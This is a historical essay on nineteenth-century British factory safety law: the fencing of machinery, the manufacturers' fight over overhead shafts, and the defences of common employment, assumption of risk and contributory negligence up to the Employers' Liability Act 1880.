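Suppose that Ann works for Kay, who rents part of the weaving shed and owns the loom Ann tends. On a literal reading of section 99, Kay takes Holt's place as occupier for an offence concerning Ann, even though the wheels that hurt her are part of Holt's gearing. If Ann's twenty-year-old brother also works for Kay and catches his hand in the same wheels, Holt is liable.

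Finally, suppose the inspector had charged Holt in January for leaving these wheels uncovered, and the magistrates had decided the wheels were safe where they stood. Holt could not then be fined under section 82 for Ann's injury. The inspector could try section 81 again, perhaps before the same magistrates, but they could impose at most an order to fence and a £10 fine, which would go to the Exchequer.

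### Damages at public expense

The 1844 Act had allowed the government, with a minister's approval, to sue for damages on an injured worker's behalf and pay for the case. Damages were better for the worker than a share of a fine because they were meant to match the loss. The funding mattered because a worker who had just lost a hand was unlikely to be able to afford a lawyer.

The idea grew out of Lord Ashley's private efforts. Raw records that he paid for at least one lawsuit by an injured child, *Cotterell v Stocks*, heard at Liverpool in 1842, and that he sent a mutilated girl named Mary Howorth to his solicitor. The parliamentary committee he chaired had recommended in 1841 that employers pay compensation when they negligently left a machine uncovered.

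Ministers seldom used the power. Sir George Grey, who was Home Secretary for thirteen years in all from 1846, approved few claims. Raw describes government intervention between master and servant as a revolutionary idea at the time, and a minister who disliked it could decline to approve a case. Inspectors also often persuaded employers to pay something voluntarily, which was cheaper than going to court. Horner encouraged the widow of a man named Ashworth to sue, and the employers settled after the trial judge pressed both sides to compromise. They paid £150, one and a half times the highest fine under the 1878 Act.

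The fines did not make up for the lack of damages actions, because injured workers only occasionally received any of the money. Raw reports that even these payments stopped after 1856. The Factory Act of that year made much of the gearing subject to the notice and arbitration procedure. The inspectors thought arbitration too expensive and risky, so they stopped serving notices. Occupiers could not be fined for ignoring notices they had never received, so there was no money to pass on to victims.

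Parliament left the publicly funded action out of the 1878 Act. By then the courts had held that a worker could sue without the Home Office, but the worker had to raise the money for the case.

### How often inspectors prosecuted

Inspectors ordinarily relied on persuasion, for safety as well as for compensation. They could not have taken every offender to court. The 1867 Act alone added 21,000 premises, according to Raw. Another Act of that year required local authorities to inspect the smaller workshops, but they failed to do so, according to Hutchins and Harrison's *A History of Factory Legislation* (1911), and the factory inspectors took over that work too in 1871. Women joined the department from 1893, but *Women in the Factory* notes that they were few up to 1914.

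Inspectors may also have worried about losing cases. Hansard records that in August 1895 Geoffrey Drage, an MP for Derby, asked the Home Secretary, Sir Matthew Ridley, how far an inspector was responsible for a prosecution that a magistrate considered vexatious. He also asked whether anyone kept a register of failed prosecutions, and what percentage failed. Ridley replied that the Chief Inspector's annual report contained a complete list of convictions. Such a list doesn't show how often inspectors lost or decided not to prosecute.

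W. G. Carson, A. E. Peacock, Clark Nardinelli, and Peter Bartrip and Paul Fenn have used these records to argue about how impartially inspectors and magistrates applied the law, without reaching agreement. Bartrip (1985), in *Success or failure?*, replied to Peacock's 1984 article, "The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts, 1833–55", and Nardinelli (1985) offered his own explanation in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*. Peacock (1985) then asked in *Factory Act Prosecutions* whether there was a hidden consensus among them.

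Conviction rates are hard to interpret partly because inspectors chose which cases to prosecute. If they found a hundred open wheels, persuaded ninety occupiers to promise covers and prosecuted the other ten, winning nine times, their conviction rate would be 90 per cent, although the courts would have punished only nine offences in a hundred. This would have been an efficient way for a small staff to protect workers if the ninety occupiers covered their wheels, but if they did nothing, the inspectors would have let most offenders go. The conviction rate would be the same either way, so a historian would need to know whether the occupiers kept their promises.

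Voluntary payments are just as hard to judge. They reached victims faster than a lawsuit would have, and some of those victims would have lost in court. But an employer who paid as a favour could choose the amount, and other mill-owners did not learn from a private payment that leaving a wheel unguarded might be expensive.

### Whether fencing reduced injuries

Recorded factory deaths rose from about forty-five a year to more than 400, but wider reporting explains much of the increase, so the rise does not show that fencing had failed. Raw takes both the figures and this explanation from Bartrip and Burman's *The Wounded Soldiers of Industry* (1983).

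The law came to cover many more workplaces. After the extensions of the 1860s, the 1878 Act brought in almost all manufacturing, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ministry of Labour (H.M. Factory Inspectorate)*. Deaths in newly covered workplaces entered the figures for the first time, even if people had been dying there at the same rate for decades.

A larger workforce cannot explain the whole rise. Forty-five deaths among the 1.3 million people in textile factories is about 3.5 a year for every 100,000 workers. At that rate, 400 deaths would require more than eleven million workers, far more than all of British manufacturing employed. The newly covered trades must have been more dangerous than textiles, or occupiers must have begun reporting deaths more reliably, or the risk must have grown. The totals do not separate these causes.

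The death figures also include deaths that machinery did not cause, because the 1878 Act required occupiers to report every fatal accident to a worker in the factory. A fatal fall from a ladder was counted along with a death caused by a shaft. The injury figures were closer to a count of machine injuries, because they were limited mainly to injuries from machinery, hot materials and explosions. But they left out anyone who was back at work within forty-eight hours, including poor workers who returned while still injured.

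To measure what fencing achieved, a historian would need to compare injuries from one kind of machine before and after occupiers fenced it, under the same reporting rules, and know how many people worked near it. *Factory fatalities and regulation in Britain, 1878-1913* (Bartrip and Fenn, 1988) covers a period better suited to this than earlier ones, because most of manufacturing was already under inspection by 1878. But Parliament widened the fencing rules in 1891 and 1895.

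Deaths on the docks fell by 40 per cent, from 115 in 1899 to 69 in 1939, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Reducing the dangers of dock work* (2026). Safety law became more detailed during this period, but much of the danger on a dock came from things other than unfenced machinery. A similar fall in factory deaths would therefore not prove that fences had caused it. The dock statistics also divided accidents so finely that some categories had only a few deaths a year, which helped investigators identify particular hazards and look for ways to prevent them.

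The evidence that guarding prevented injuries is much better for individual machines. A boxed shaft cannot catch a weaver's hair. A cover on the wheel that injured William Dodd's sister would very probably have saved the fingers of the man hurt in the same machine a week later. But fencing would not have protected a child sweeping under a moving mule or a weaver in the path of a flying shuttle, so the figures would still have included many accidents even if everyone had obeyed the fencing rules.

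## The dispute over overhead shafts, 1854 to 1856

The 1844 Act required occupiers to fence all their mill-gearing, but until 1854 officials did not enforce this for shafts more than seven feet from the floor. They accepted the mill-owners' argument that such shafts did not endanger a careful worker and that boxing them in would waste money. Lord Palmerston, the Home Secretary, then asked the inspectors to enforce the Act as written. On 31 January 1854 they sent manufacturers a circular saying that every shaft had to be fenced, whatever its height, and that enforcement would begin after 1 June.

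A shaft above head height could still kill someone standing on the floor, because straps hung from it. If a strap slipped off its drum, it could fall across the turning shaft and wind around it, an accident known as lapping. The strap then pulled up anyone who was holding the other end or had a foot caught in it.

### Two orders and a retreat

Manufacturers met in Manchester and set up the Factory Law Amendment Association. According to Yarmie's *Employers' Organizations in Mid-Victorian England*, eighty-five delegates from forty-two towns went to the Home Office to ask for an end to both overhead fencing and factory inspection. Yarmie writes that the delegates made no impression on the government, but on 15 March a second circular suspended the first.

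The new circular suggested cheaper precautions. Mills could fit strap-hooks, which stopped a loose strap from lapping round the shaft. They could also stop the shafts before anyone adjusted the gear or whitewashed the ceiling, and have men who worked near shafts wear close-fitting clothes. If someone was hurt in a factory that had taken no precautions, the occupier could expect a prosecution. According to the circular, the best proof that a precaution satisfied the law would be "the absence of accidents hereafter".

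The delegates had promised that mills would use hooks, but few in Lancashire did. Leonard Horner, the inspector there, reported two deaths the following winter. In November, a strap at Oldham caught a young man's foot and dragged him up to the shaft, fracturing his skull. Five magistrates, three of whom owned unfenced machinery, dismissed the case against his employer without giving a reason. A few weeks later, a shaft ten or eleven feet from the floor killed a man of twenty-nine. The magistrates in that case convicted, but imposed the minimum fine of £10.

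On 8 January 1855 the Home Office withdrew the concession and told the inspectors to prosecute without waiting for an accident. Palmerston said the object of the law was "to prevent accidents, not to punish for them".

The manufacturers responded by forming the National Association of Factory Occupiers at a meeting in Manchester on 17 April 1855. Henry Morley described the meeting in *Death's Cyphering-Book*, published in Household Words. By Yarmie's account, the association's members employed at least 250,000 people. It planned to raise £5,000 by charging them two shillings for each horsepower of their engines.

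The Association's aims went beyond shafts. Morley had obtained its private papers and summarised them in *More Grist to the Mill* (1855). The Association wanted to end the inspectors' power to question workers in private, stop them advising injured workers how to sue, and let mill-owners sit as magistrates in factory cases. It also warned the trade against any compromise on shafts, "whether of hooks or otherwise", although the earlier deputation had itself offered hooks.

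### The case against fencing

Harriet Martineau wrote the fullest defence of the manufacturers, *The Factory Controversy* (1855). She accepted some regulation and, as Raw notes, supported inspection of coal mines and limits on the hours of women and children. The *Westminster Review* rejected her essay for its intemperate tone, and the Association then paid her 100 guineas and published it as a pamphlet.

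She began by arguing that people seldom touched the shafts. Only eleven or twelve people a year died on them, and she thought most of these had climbed up, often against orders, to a danger that their employers had deliberately put out of reach. She argued that the law could not protect people from every such act, any more than it could bar every window in case someone jumped out.

She also relied on expert opinion that casing would make mills more dangerous. William Fairbairn, a leading authority on mill-gearing, had reported in December 1853 that fencing horizontal shafts was neither practicable nor safe, and he thought strap-hooks would make things worse. A speaker at one of the Manchester meetings had warned that cotton dust would collect inside miles of wooden casing and interfere with the oiling. A spark could then set the dust alight, and the fire would spread from shaft to shaft faster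 than anyone could put it out. If the speaker was right, fencing could kill far more people than the shafts did.

The Association's chairman also argued from accident rates. The inspected factories employed about 700,000 people and had some 4,000 accidents a year, or one for every 175 workers. Forty-two of the accidents were fatal, or about one death for every 17,000 workers, a much lower rate than in coal mines.

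Finally, Martineau believed that injured workers already had a remedy in the ordinary courts. Raw points out that she did not understand how rarely an employee could recover damages there.

### Horner and Morley reply

Horner shared many of Martineau's economic beliefs, including the belief that the state should generally leave trade alone. But he did not think that workers in a crowded labour market could refuse dangerous work. Raw quotes his report for 1843, which said that there was "no such thing as freedom of labour" under such competition for jobs. He called it "mere sophism" to pretend that only women and children needed protection from machines.

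The inspectors answered the engineering objections by looking at mills that had already fenced their shafts. Thomas Howell, whose district included part of Cheshire, visited a factory at Hyde that had enclosed several hundred feet of shafting in wood. He had a length of casing taken down after more than six months and found no cotton dust inside, as Morley reported in *Fencing with Humanity* (1855). A single length of casing from one well-managed mill could not rule out fires elsewhere, but Howell also found that mills in the west of England had cased their shafts without trouble.

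The evidence on hooks was broader. About 1,500 of the 2,000 factories in the Yorkshire inspector's district had fitted them to some extent, and in six months he had heard of no accident caused by a lapping strap or a hook. Fairbairn's forecast had deserved weight, but by 1855 hooks were widely used and what he feared had not happened.

As for disobedience, *More Grist to the Mill* described two recent inquests. In the first, a boy of fifteen had taken hold of a strap to help two people mend it. The shaft pulled him up and tore off both his legs at the knee. Witnesses said that his employers had often cautioned him and that he was too ready to help others. In the second, a man of twenty-two had the job of throwing a strap over a pulley eight feet from the floor while the machine was running. He had wound the end round his hand so as not to drop it, and when the strap lapped round the shaft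 he could not let go. The jury decided that only the dead man was to blame.

The boy may have broken a rule, but the man was doing his work and made a mistake with a rope that almost anybody might make. The height of the shaft did not protect him, even though he had not climbed anywhere. Morley estimated that at least half of those killed were blameless. He based this on his own reading of inquest reports, but the manufacturers had given no better figure for the share who were to blame.

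### What the accident figures could prove

*Fencing with Humanity* used figures from a half-year in which factories reported about 2,000 accidents. Twenty-one people died, 282 lost part of a hand, 28 lost an arm or leg, 250 broke bones and more than 100 suffered serious injuries to the head or face. The remaining 1,272 had cuts, tears and bruises.

Morley wrote in June 1855 that "deadly shafts" mangled or killed two thousand people a year. Martineau called this a monstrous exaggeration and countered with her figure of twelve deaths. Her figure left out people whom shafts had maimed, while his included people hurt by looms, mules and other machines that casing the shafts would not have made safer. Morley replied in Dickens's *Household Words* No. 304 that the true number was nearly four thousand and that he had left out the slighter injuries. This was correct for machinery in general but did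 not answer her point about shafts.

He had made the same mistake in 1854, when he blamed the seven-foot concession for 106 deaths and more than 11,000 injuries in three years. That is about 3,900 casualties a year, or nearly all the accidents caused by factory machinery of any kind. He also said that the law bound mill-owners to prevent all but about a hundred of the accidents in a half-year, but they had no duty to fence a working machine until an inspector asked them to.

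Raw concludes that Dickens's side won the argument despite some statistical inaccuracies. On the numbers alone, Martineau was closer to the question in dispute, because fencing shafts could have prevented at most about twelve deaths a year. But those twelve were still more than a quarter of all deaths from factory machinery.

The chairman's rates were accurate enough, but they covered a single year. Over thirty years in a mill, an annual risk of one in 175 comes to about a one-in-six chance of an accident. Roughly a third of the accidents were serious, so about 6 per cent of workers could expect to be killed, maimed or badly injured in that time. The rates also averaged the risk over everyone in the mill, though most workers never handled a strap on an overhead shaft. The risk to the few who did must have been much higher.

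Morley refused to argue about rates. He pointed out in *Death's Cyphering-Book* that murderers also killed only a tiny fraction of the population each year, and nobody proposed to abolish the police for that reason. He thought even one preventable death a year would justify a law. This was too strong, since almost any death is preventable at some price. But the chairman's percentages could not settle the matter either, because a small risk is still worth removing if removing it is cheap.

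Fencing shafts seems to have been cheap. *Household Words* gave three examples from the inspector for Scotland, where mills had cased 350 feet of shafting for £6, 251 feet for £8 4s. and 324 feet for £16 4s., or between fourpence and a shilling a foot. At a shilling a foot, the £5,000 that the Association hoped to raise would have cased nearly nineteen miles of shafting. The inspector may have picked cheap examples, but typical costs would have to have been many times higher to support the claim that fencing would ruin the industry.

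### Whether a harmless shaft was "securely fenced"

The Act required gearing to be "securely fenced" but did not define what this meant for a shaft near the ceiling. The Association argued that if a shaft had never hurt anyone in a particular mill, its position already kept people safe and the law required nothing more. The inspectors replied that similar shafts had killed people in other mills, so a shaft without a casing was not secure, even if it had never hurt anyone.

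The circular of March 1854 had made the Association's position easier to defend, because it treated an absence of accidents as the best proof that a mill was complying. On that view, an inspector could hardly ever prosecute before somebody was hurt, although in January 1855 Palmerston ordered inspectors to do exactly that.

A record free of accidents was also poor evidence that a mill was safe. Even if the whole country had had only 2,000 factories, the number in the Yorkshire inspector's district alone, twelve deaths a year on shafts would have meant an average of one death per factory about every 167 years. A mill could therefore run for decades with a lethal shaft and have no fatal accident. The same problem applied to injuries, though they were more frequent.

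The two sides agreed to put the question to the Court of Queen's Bench through one of the prosecutions. Martineau argued that there should be no convictions until the judges had answered it, and at least one inspector stopped bringing disputed cases in the meantime. In January 1856 *Household Words* reported that it had enquired and found no such case before the court. As long as everyone expected a ruling, the manufacturers had the benefit of the doubt without having to argue the point. The judges eventually held that occupiers had to fence even shafts above their workers' reach.

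### The fund and the Ashworth case

At a meeting in March 1855, the manufacturers resolved to defend prosecutions that their committee thought suitable, and to pay any "penalties or damages" out of the common fund. But in a special report dated July and signed on 7 August, the Association announced that it would pay no penalties under the Factory Acts. Martineau accused Morley of ignoring this statement. Morley replied that his article had gone on sale on 25 July, before the statement existed, and he suspected that the article had prompted it.

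The original plan would have removed most of an owner's reason to fence his shafts. A mill with a 40-horsepower engine might have 200 feet of open shafting, which would cost £10 to case at a shilling a foot. If the owner has a one-in-five chance each year of a £10 fine, leaving the shaft open costs him £2 a year on average, and the casing pays for itself in five years. Once he joins the fund, he pays £4 whether he fences or not, and other members pay his fines, so he has no financial reason to buy the casing. The Association charged by horsepower, so it did not charge more for open shafts, as an insurer might have.

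Horner thought that mill-owners did make such calculations. Writing about illegal overtime in a report that Karl Marx quoted in *Condition of Factory Laborers* (1857), he said that they "calculate upon the chance of not being found out" and see that they would still make a profit after paying the fines.

The Association continued to pay for lawyers after August. Yarmie records that it spent more than £1,500 on deputations, advertising, management and the defence of its members. Both defendants it supported lost and had to pay costs, and Sir George Grey, by then Home Secretary, called the Association a "combination to resist the law". Its advertising, which encouraged employers to ignore the rules on shafts, was more effective than its legal defence. The inspectors found mills fitting hooks in every district except Lancashire and places that followed Lancashire's example. But Lancashire owners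 had opposed the rules before the Association existed, so the Association may have strengthened their resistance more than created it.

Employers feared damages more than fines, as Ashworth's case showed. He died while trying to disentangle some straps. Martineau wrote that he "threw away his life" and must have known that he was in danger and disobeying orders. His employers still settled his widow's claim for £150, fifteen times the fine magistrates had imposed for the death of the twenty-nine-year-old man. They were also liable for the legal costs, which Raw found that the Association paid. Because the case was settled, it did not establish a right to compensation for later widows.

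### The 1856 Act

By March 1856 the Association thought opinion had moved far enough in its favour to go to Parliament, and Colonel Wilson Patten introduced its Bill. The resulting Act moved gearing to the notice and arbitration procedure if only men were liable to touch it. Some inspectors had predicted endless disputes if gearing came under that procedure. One of them had found about 1,700 dangerous points on the shafting and gearing of a single mill, according to a speaker in Hansard.

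Yarmie calls the Act a minor victory for the manufacturers, but it mattered more to men who worked near overhead shafts. The three men in their twenties whose deaths Horner and Morley had publicised were all at work when a strap dragged them up to a shaft, and the automatic duty no longer covered men like them in their own right. In a joint report that Marx quoted, the inspectors objected that the Act still covered people who worked beside the gearing every day and knew its dangers, but had withdrawn protection from those whom an employer sent up to it on a special order, who were less likely to know them. The inspectors also objected to the arbitrators, who had to be skilled in building the machinery concerned. In practice, this meant engineers and machine-makers, whose customers were the factory occupiers.

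Factories reported 1,919 accidents and twenty deaths in the six months to October 1856, almost the same as in the half-year whose figures Morley had used before the new Act. The Act had been in force for only part of those six months. The figures therefore do not support Marx, who blamed the Act for these accidents and deaths.

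## The defences that left injured workers unpaid

An injured worker who sued in the ordinary courts, as Martineau thought he could, had to prove negligence. Even then, the employer could rely on three defences. Under common employment, the employer was not liable if a fellow worker's carelessness had caused the injury. Under assumption of risk, he was not liable if the worker had known of the danger and accepted it. Under contributory negligence, the worker lost the whole claim if his own carelessness had helped cause the injury.

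Ann, the weaver, was hurt after the overlooker, Pickup, left the gearing uncovered. If she sued her employer, Holt, for negligence, he could argue that the careless person was Pickup, her fellow employee. If she had seen the open wheels and kept weaving, he could argue that she had accepted the danger. If she had reached across them to save time, he could argue that she had helped to cause her injury. Any one of these defences could defeat her negligence claim, but a claim under the fencing statute followed different rules.

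### A butcher's van and two railways

Charles Priestley, a butcher's servant, is the first English worker known to have sued an employer over an accident at work. Stein (2003), in *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence*, reconstructed the case from law reports and local newspapers. On 30 May 1835 Priestley's employer, Thomas Fowler of Market Deeping, Lincolnshire, sent him off with a van full of mutton. The driver told Fowler that he ought to be ashamed of sending out such a dangerous load, and Fowler called him a damned fool. South of Peterborough the front axle cracked, the van overturned and about four hundredweight of meat fell on Priestley, breaking his thigh. He spent nineteen weeks at an inn, and his care cost £50. A jury awarded him £100.

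The Court of Exchequer overturned the award in November 1837. Lord Abinger, its chief judge, found no precedent for the claim, so he considered the consequences of allowing it. If Fowler was liable, he reasoned, a master might have to pay a footman injured by a drunken coachman, or a servant whom the chambermaid had put in a damp bed. Abinger also thought that Priestley could judge the load at least as well as Fowler and could have refused to ride. He added that servants who could expect damages would take less care.

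The fullest argument for the rule came in the Massachusetts case *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842). Farwell drove trains for two dollars a day. On 30 October 1837 his engine ran off the rails at a switch, and a wheel crushed his right hand. For the purposes of the case, the company accepted that a switchman named Whitcomb had left the switch in the wrong position.

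Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw held that Farwell could not recover damages. He reasoned that anyone who took a job accepted its ordinary risks, including careless workmates, and that the law presumed wages reflected those risks. Shaw also thought the rule would make work safer, because each worker could watch the others, report misconduct and leave if the employer did nothing. He believed this would protect workers better than a right to damages.

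An English court adopted the rule in *Hutchinson v York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway* (1850). A railway labourer had died when the company carriage taking him to or from work collided with another. Baron Alderson held that the labourer had accepted the risk of his fellow workers' carelessness when he took the job. The company had a duty to take reasonable care to hire competent people, and his widow had not shown that it had failed to.

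In the companion case, *Wigmore v Jay*, a bricklayer died when a scaffold collapsed. The foreman had ignored a warning that part of it was unsound, a defect the bricklayer could not have discovered. The bricklayer's widow lost because the employer was not liable for a competent foreman's carelessness, and she had not proved that this foreman was incompetent.

### Which case created the rule

Stein argues that *Hutchinson* created common employment, though lawyers usually trace it to *Priestley*. Priestley complained that Fowler himself had sent out an overloaded van, and neither side's lawyers ever raised a workmate's carelessness. Stein reads the case as a failed attempt to establish that masters owed their servants a duty of care. Most of the Victorian judges and textbook writers who discussed it read it the same way, and they cited *Hutchinson* or later cases for common employment.

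Carey (1910) had already made part of this argument in *Employers' Liability in England Prior to the Act of 1880*. He noted that Abinger's remarks about fellow servants were unnecessary to the decision, and that *Hutchinson* was the first English case decided on that point.

Stein is convincing about what the court decided in 1837. But the judges of 1850 believed they were following *Priestley*, and Alderson called the two cases "undistinguishable in principle". They seem to have taken a rule from Abinger's examples of the coachman and the chambermaid. Those examples concerned a private household, where a footman might know the coachman's habits, but the judges applied the same reasoning to a railway.

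Munsell (2025), in *Bad Precedent*, criticises Abinger for ignoring vicarious liability, which English judges had recognised since at least 1676. If Stein is right that Priestley was complaining of his master's own conduct, the doctrine would have done little for Priestley. It would have been much more useful to Hutchinson's widow, because the company would have been liable for its servants' carelessness if a stranger had died in the same collision.

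### Managers as fellow workers

Scottish courts had taken the opposite view. In *Sword v Cameron* (1839), which Carey describes, a stone from a blast injured a quarryman. He won even though he knew how the quarry did its blasting, because the practice was dangerous and the employer was responsible for the workmen in charge of it.

The House of Lords brought Scotland into line with England in *Bartonshill Coal v Reid* (1858). Lindsay, an engineman, had failed to stop the winding engine that was bringing two miners, Reid and McGuire, up from a pit. It carried them over the headgear, and they fell back down the shaft and died. Lord Deas, one of the Scottish judges, had reasoned that the owner had a duty to convey the miners safely and could not escape it by giving the job to somebody else. Lord Cranworth held instead that raising the miners was part of the common employment of all three men.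 Cranworth had been one of the judges in *Hutchinson*, and Stein notes that he attached the whole of Shaw's opinion to his judgment in the companion case about McGuire.

*Wilson v Merry* (1868) extended the rule to managers. An underground manager had built a platform across a pit shaft near Hamilton, and it interfered with the ventilation. Gas collected and exploded in November 1863, killing a miner, Henry Wilson. His mother, Euphemia Wilson, sued, according to BAILII's report of an earlier stage of the case, *Weir or Wilson v. Merry & Cunningham*. A jury awarded her £300, but the House of Lords found for the owners. It held that they had done enough by choosing competent managers and supplying adequate materials, and that the man who built the platform was only Wilson's fellow worker.

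Alexander Macdonald, a former miner who became an MP, had spent a large sum on the mother's case. The owners' general manager was supposed to be the real manager of the pit but, according to Macdonald's account in Hansard, the manager admitted when pressed in evidence that he did not know whether there was any coal in it.

After *Wilson*, an owner could avoid nearly all liability by leaving the business to managers. A small master who ran his own workshop might have to pay for his mistakes, but a large company almost never did, because it could act only through its employees. In *Sneddon v Mossend Iron Company* (1876), a Scottish court held that a coalmaster who had left a pit entirely to competent managers was not liable for a miner's death, even if those managers were at fault. Mr Justice Byles had pointed out in 1862 that if an employer was liable only for defects he knew about, then the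 more he neglected his business, the less he would have to pay.

### Whether wages had already paid for the risk

The Attorney General, Sir John Holker, repeated Shaw's argument about wages in 1876, when Macdonald brought in a Bill to abolish common employment. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for 24 May, he told MPs that miners earned more than most other workers and that some reportedly drank champagne every day. He suggested that their wages might be high because the work was exhausting, unpleasant or dangerous.

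Holker's own list shows how weak this evidence was. Farwell, too, had earned less in his previous job as a machinist, but the railway may have been paying him more for skill or responsibility. To show that workers were paid extra for danger, Shaw and Holker would have had to compare jobs that differed in danger and little else, and neither did.

Even a wage that matched the risk exactly would not have supported an injured worker. By the mill-owners' own figures for 1855, about one factory worker in 17,000 died in an accident each year. Holker guessed that a jury might award a miner's family £500 for his death. At that value, fair payment for a factory worker's risk would have been about sevenpence a year. A man who died after ten years would have received less than six shillings in total for the risk, and his widow would have had almost nothing unless he had bought insurance.

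A weaver also could not easily bargain for a casing around an overhead shaft. The shaft ran above the whole room, so if she offered to take a penny less a week in return for a casing, her employer would have had to protect everyone in exchange for one worker's cut in pay. She could threaten to leave, but another weaver might take her place. Byles said in *Clarke v Holmes* (1862) that "the workman ordinarily has no choice". Children had even less power to negotiate.

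Carey also objected that the contract was imaginary. Employers and workers had hardly ever discussed who should pay for injuries caused by a careless workmate, so the judges were adding their own term and attributing it to both sides. Shaw was fairly open about this, writing that courts drew implied promises from what was best for everyone concerned. His argument from contract therefore depended on his claim that the rule made work safer.

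### Whether workers could watch one another

That claim was most plausible for two people at the same machine, because one might notice that the other was drunk or clumsy before the employer did.

*Smith v Howard* (1870) was such a case. Smith worked a circular saw, and the foreman hired a boy to help him. Smith complained that the boy was no good, and the foreman promised a better assistant. Before one came, the boy's carelessness injured Smith. Smith had watched his workmate and reported the danger, as Shaw recommended. He still lost, because the court held that the foreman who had hired the boy was also a fellow worker.

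The argument was weaker where people worked apart. Farwell's lawyers said that a driver could not supervise a switchman somewhere down the line. Macdonald said of *Bartonshill* that the miners in the cage could not have reached Lindsay without going into the engine-house. He added that they might have shared an employment with Lindsay but not a risk, since nothing they did in the pit could have hurt him.

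Shaw replied that courts could not draw a workable line between near and distant workers. Two blacksmiths might work independently a few feet apart, while men making a single rope might be hundreds of feet apart and out of sight of each other. This was a real difficulty. But he also said that the employer's exemption followed from the implied contract, whether or not workers could protect themselves. He had defended that contract by saying that workers could watch one another, and his opponents had given him a case where they could not, so his defence of the contract did not cover it.

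Shaw had also said that railways and innkeepers owed special duties to their customers because the law placed a risk on whoever could best guard against it. By that test the Boston and Worcester should have paid Farwell, because it had appointed Whitcomb and could instruct or dismiss him.

The rule also depended on who paid the worker's wages. Shaw thought that Farwell might have won if one company had owned the track and another the trains, because he and the switchman would then have had different employers. The House of Lords reached a similar result in *Johnson v Lindsay* (1891), where two contractors were working on one building and an employee of one injured an employee of the other. According to The Spectator, the Lords ruled that the defence required a common employer as well as common employment. If Ann had worked for Kay, who rented part of Holt's weaving shed, she could have sued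 Holt for Pickup's carelessness in the same accident without facing this defence.

### Accepting the danger

Assumption of risk rested on the maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, meaning that a person who consents to something is not wronged by it. The idea is reasonable in itself. For example, a boxer cannot sue his opponent for an ordinary punch. Victorian judges applied it to workers who kept working at a job they knew was dangerous.

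In *Dynen v Leach* (1857), a sugar refiner had been hoisting heavy moulds in a net, but switched to a clip that gripped the rim to save money. A mould slipped out of the clip and killed a workman. Baron Bramwell accepted that running a business this way might be inhuman, but said that it "does not create a right of action" when the workman knew the facts and used the machinery voluntarily. Raw concludes that Bramwell greatly influenced other judges and used the common law to stop injured employees from recovering damages.

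An employer could contest a claim whether or not the worker had known about the danger. A worker who complained about a machine proved he knew it was dangerous, and if he then went back to work, his employer could say he had accepted the risk. If he had not noticed an obvious danger, the employer could call him careless. If the defect was too well hidden for him to find, the employer had probably not known about it either.

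*Clarke v Holmes* gave injured workers some relief. A machine's fencing had broken, and when the worker complained, the employer and the superintendent both promised to repair it but never did. The machine injured him, and the court allowed him to recover damages. Chief Justice Cockburn reasoned that the worker had accepted the machine with its fence on, so the employer could not add to the danger by leaving the fence broken.

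The judges went further in *Yarmouth v France* (1887), holding that a worker had to agree to accept the danger, fully understanding how great it was, rather than merely know about it.

The House of Lords confirmed this in *Smith v Baker* on 21 July 1891. According to e-lawresources' summary of *Smith v Baker & Sons*, Smith held a drill in place while two men took turns hitting it with a hammer. A steam crane swung loads of stone above his head. He complained about the danger but stayed, and a stone fell on him. The jury found for him, but the Court of Appeal reversed the verdict because he had kept working despite knowing the risk. The House of Lords restored it. It held that whether a worker had consented to the risk was a question of fact, and that staying in the job did not prove consent.

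After *Smith*, judges still disagreed on one point about how the defence worked, as *Assumption of Risk and Negligence* (1957) sets out. Some thought that a worker's consent meant the employer had never owed him a duty of care. Others held that the question of consent arose only after the worker had shown that the employer was negligent. The second approach was better for workers because a court would begin with what the employer had done wrong. Employers could still use the defence, but they now needed evidence that the worker had really agreed to bear the risk.

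### Any carelessness at all

Contributory negligence barred claims by other injured people as well as workers. In *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809), a rider going too fast hit a pole that a man had left across part of a road. The rider lost because he too had to take ordinary care for his own safety. Judges commonly explained the rule by causation, reasoning that if a careful rider would have avoided the pole, the rider's own carelessness had caused the injury. They also had no method for dividing a loss between two people at fault.

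In *Davies v Mann* (1842), the court softened the rule. A man had left his donkey on a highway with its forefeet tied, and a wagon ran it over. The owner recovered the donkey's value because the driver could still have avoided it by taking proper care. This seldom helped someone hurt by a machine, because the occupier's negligence in leaving a shaft bare was usually long past and the worker had the last chance to avoid the accident.

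A jury that thought an employer nine-tenths to blame and a worker one-tenth had by law to award nothing. This was especially harsh in mills, where tired workers might repeat the same movement thousands of times beside an open wheel, and a single mistake could injure them and defeat their claim. One inquest jury blamed a dead man for winding a strap round his hand. A civil jury that agreed would have awarded his family no damages.

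After *Hindle v Birtwistle*, the fencing law required occupiers to guard against workers' likely mistakes. But in an action for negligence, one such mistake could defeat the worker's whole claim until the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 let courts reduce damages in proportion to the worker's share of the blame.

### The Employers' Liability Act 1880

Macdonald's Bill of 1876 failed, although even Holker thought it a hardship that a worker could not recover when a manager was at fault. After further campaigning by the trade unions, Parliament passed a compromise in 1880. The Employers' Liability Act gave a worker the same right to sue as a stranger if the injury came from one of these causes:

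- a defect in the plant or machinery that the employer, or someone he had put in charge of it, had negligently caused or failed to find or repair;
- the negligence of a person with superintendence, meaning a supervisor who did not ordinarily do manual work;
- the negligence of someone whose orders the worker had to obey, if the injury resulted from obeying them;
- improper or defective rules or instructions from the employer;
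- the negligence of someone in charge of signals, points, an engine or a train on a railway.

Under this Act, Ann would probably have overcome the defence of common employment, because Pickup was an overlooker. Henry Wilson's mother would probably have won too, as would a British train driver in Farwell's position. The Bartonshill widows would still have lost, because Lindsay supervised nobody and his engine was not on a railway. A weaver hurt by another weaver's mistake also had no claim under the Act.

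Courts had to decide who counted as a supervisor. i-law, a legal database, summarises a dock case in which a man hired a gang of fifteen labourers, gave them their orders and could dismiss them, but also sometimes helped to unload. He failed to signal to the winchman while a load was going up, and one of the labourers was hurt. The labourer's claim raised the question of whether the man was engaged in superintendence.

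The Act also limited damages to three years' earnings for someone in the same kind of job in the same district. If Ann earned fifteen shillings a week, she could receive at most £117, even if she never worked again. The common law had no such limit. In an 1892 case reported by BAILII, a Scottish miner claimed £500 after a runaway wagon hit him. His employers asked the court to strike out his common-law claim and reduce the sum to £210 12s, which is three years' pay at twenty-seven shillings a week. The court refused, so he could pursue the larger claim, but at common law he still had to overcome the defence of common employment.

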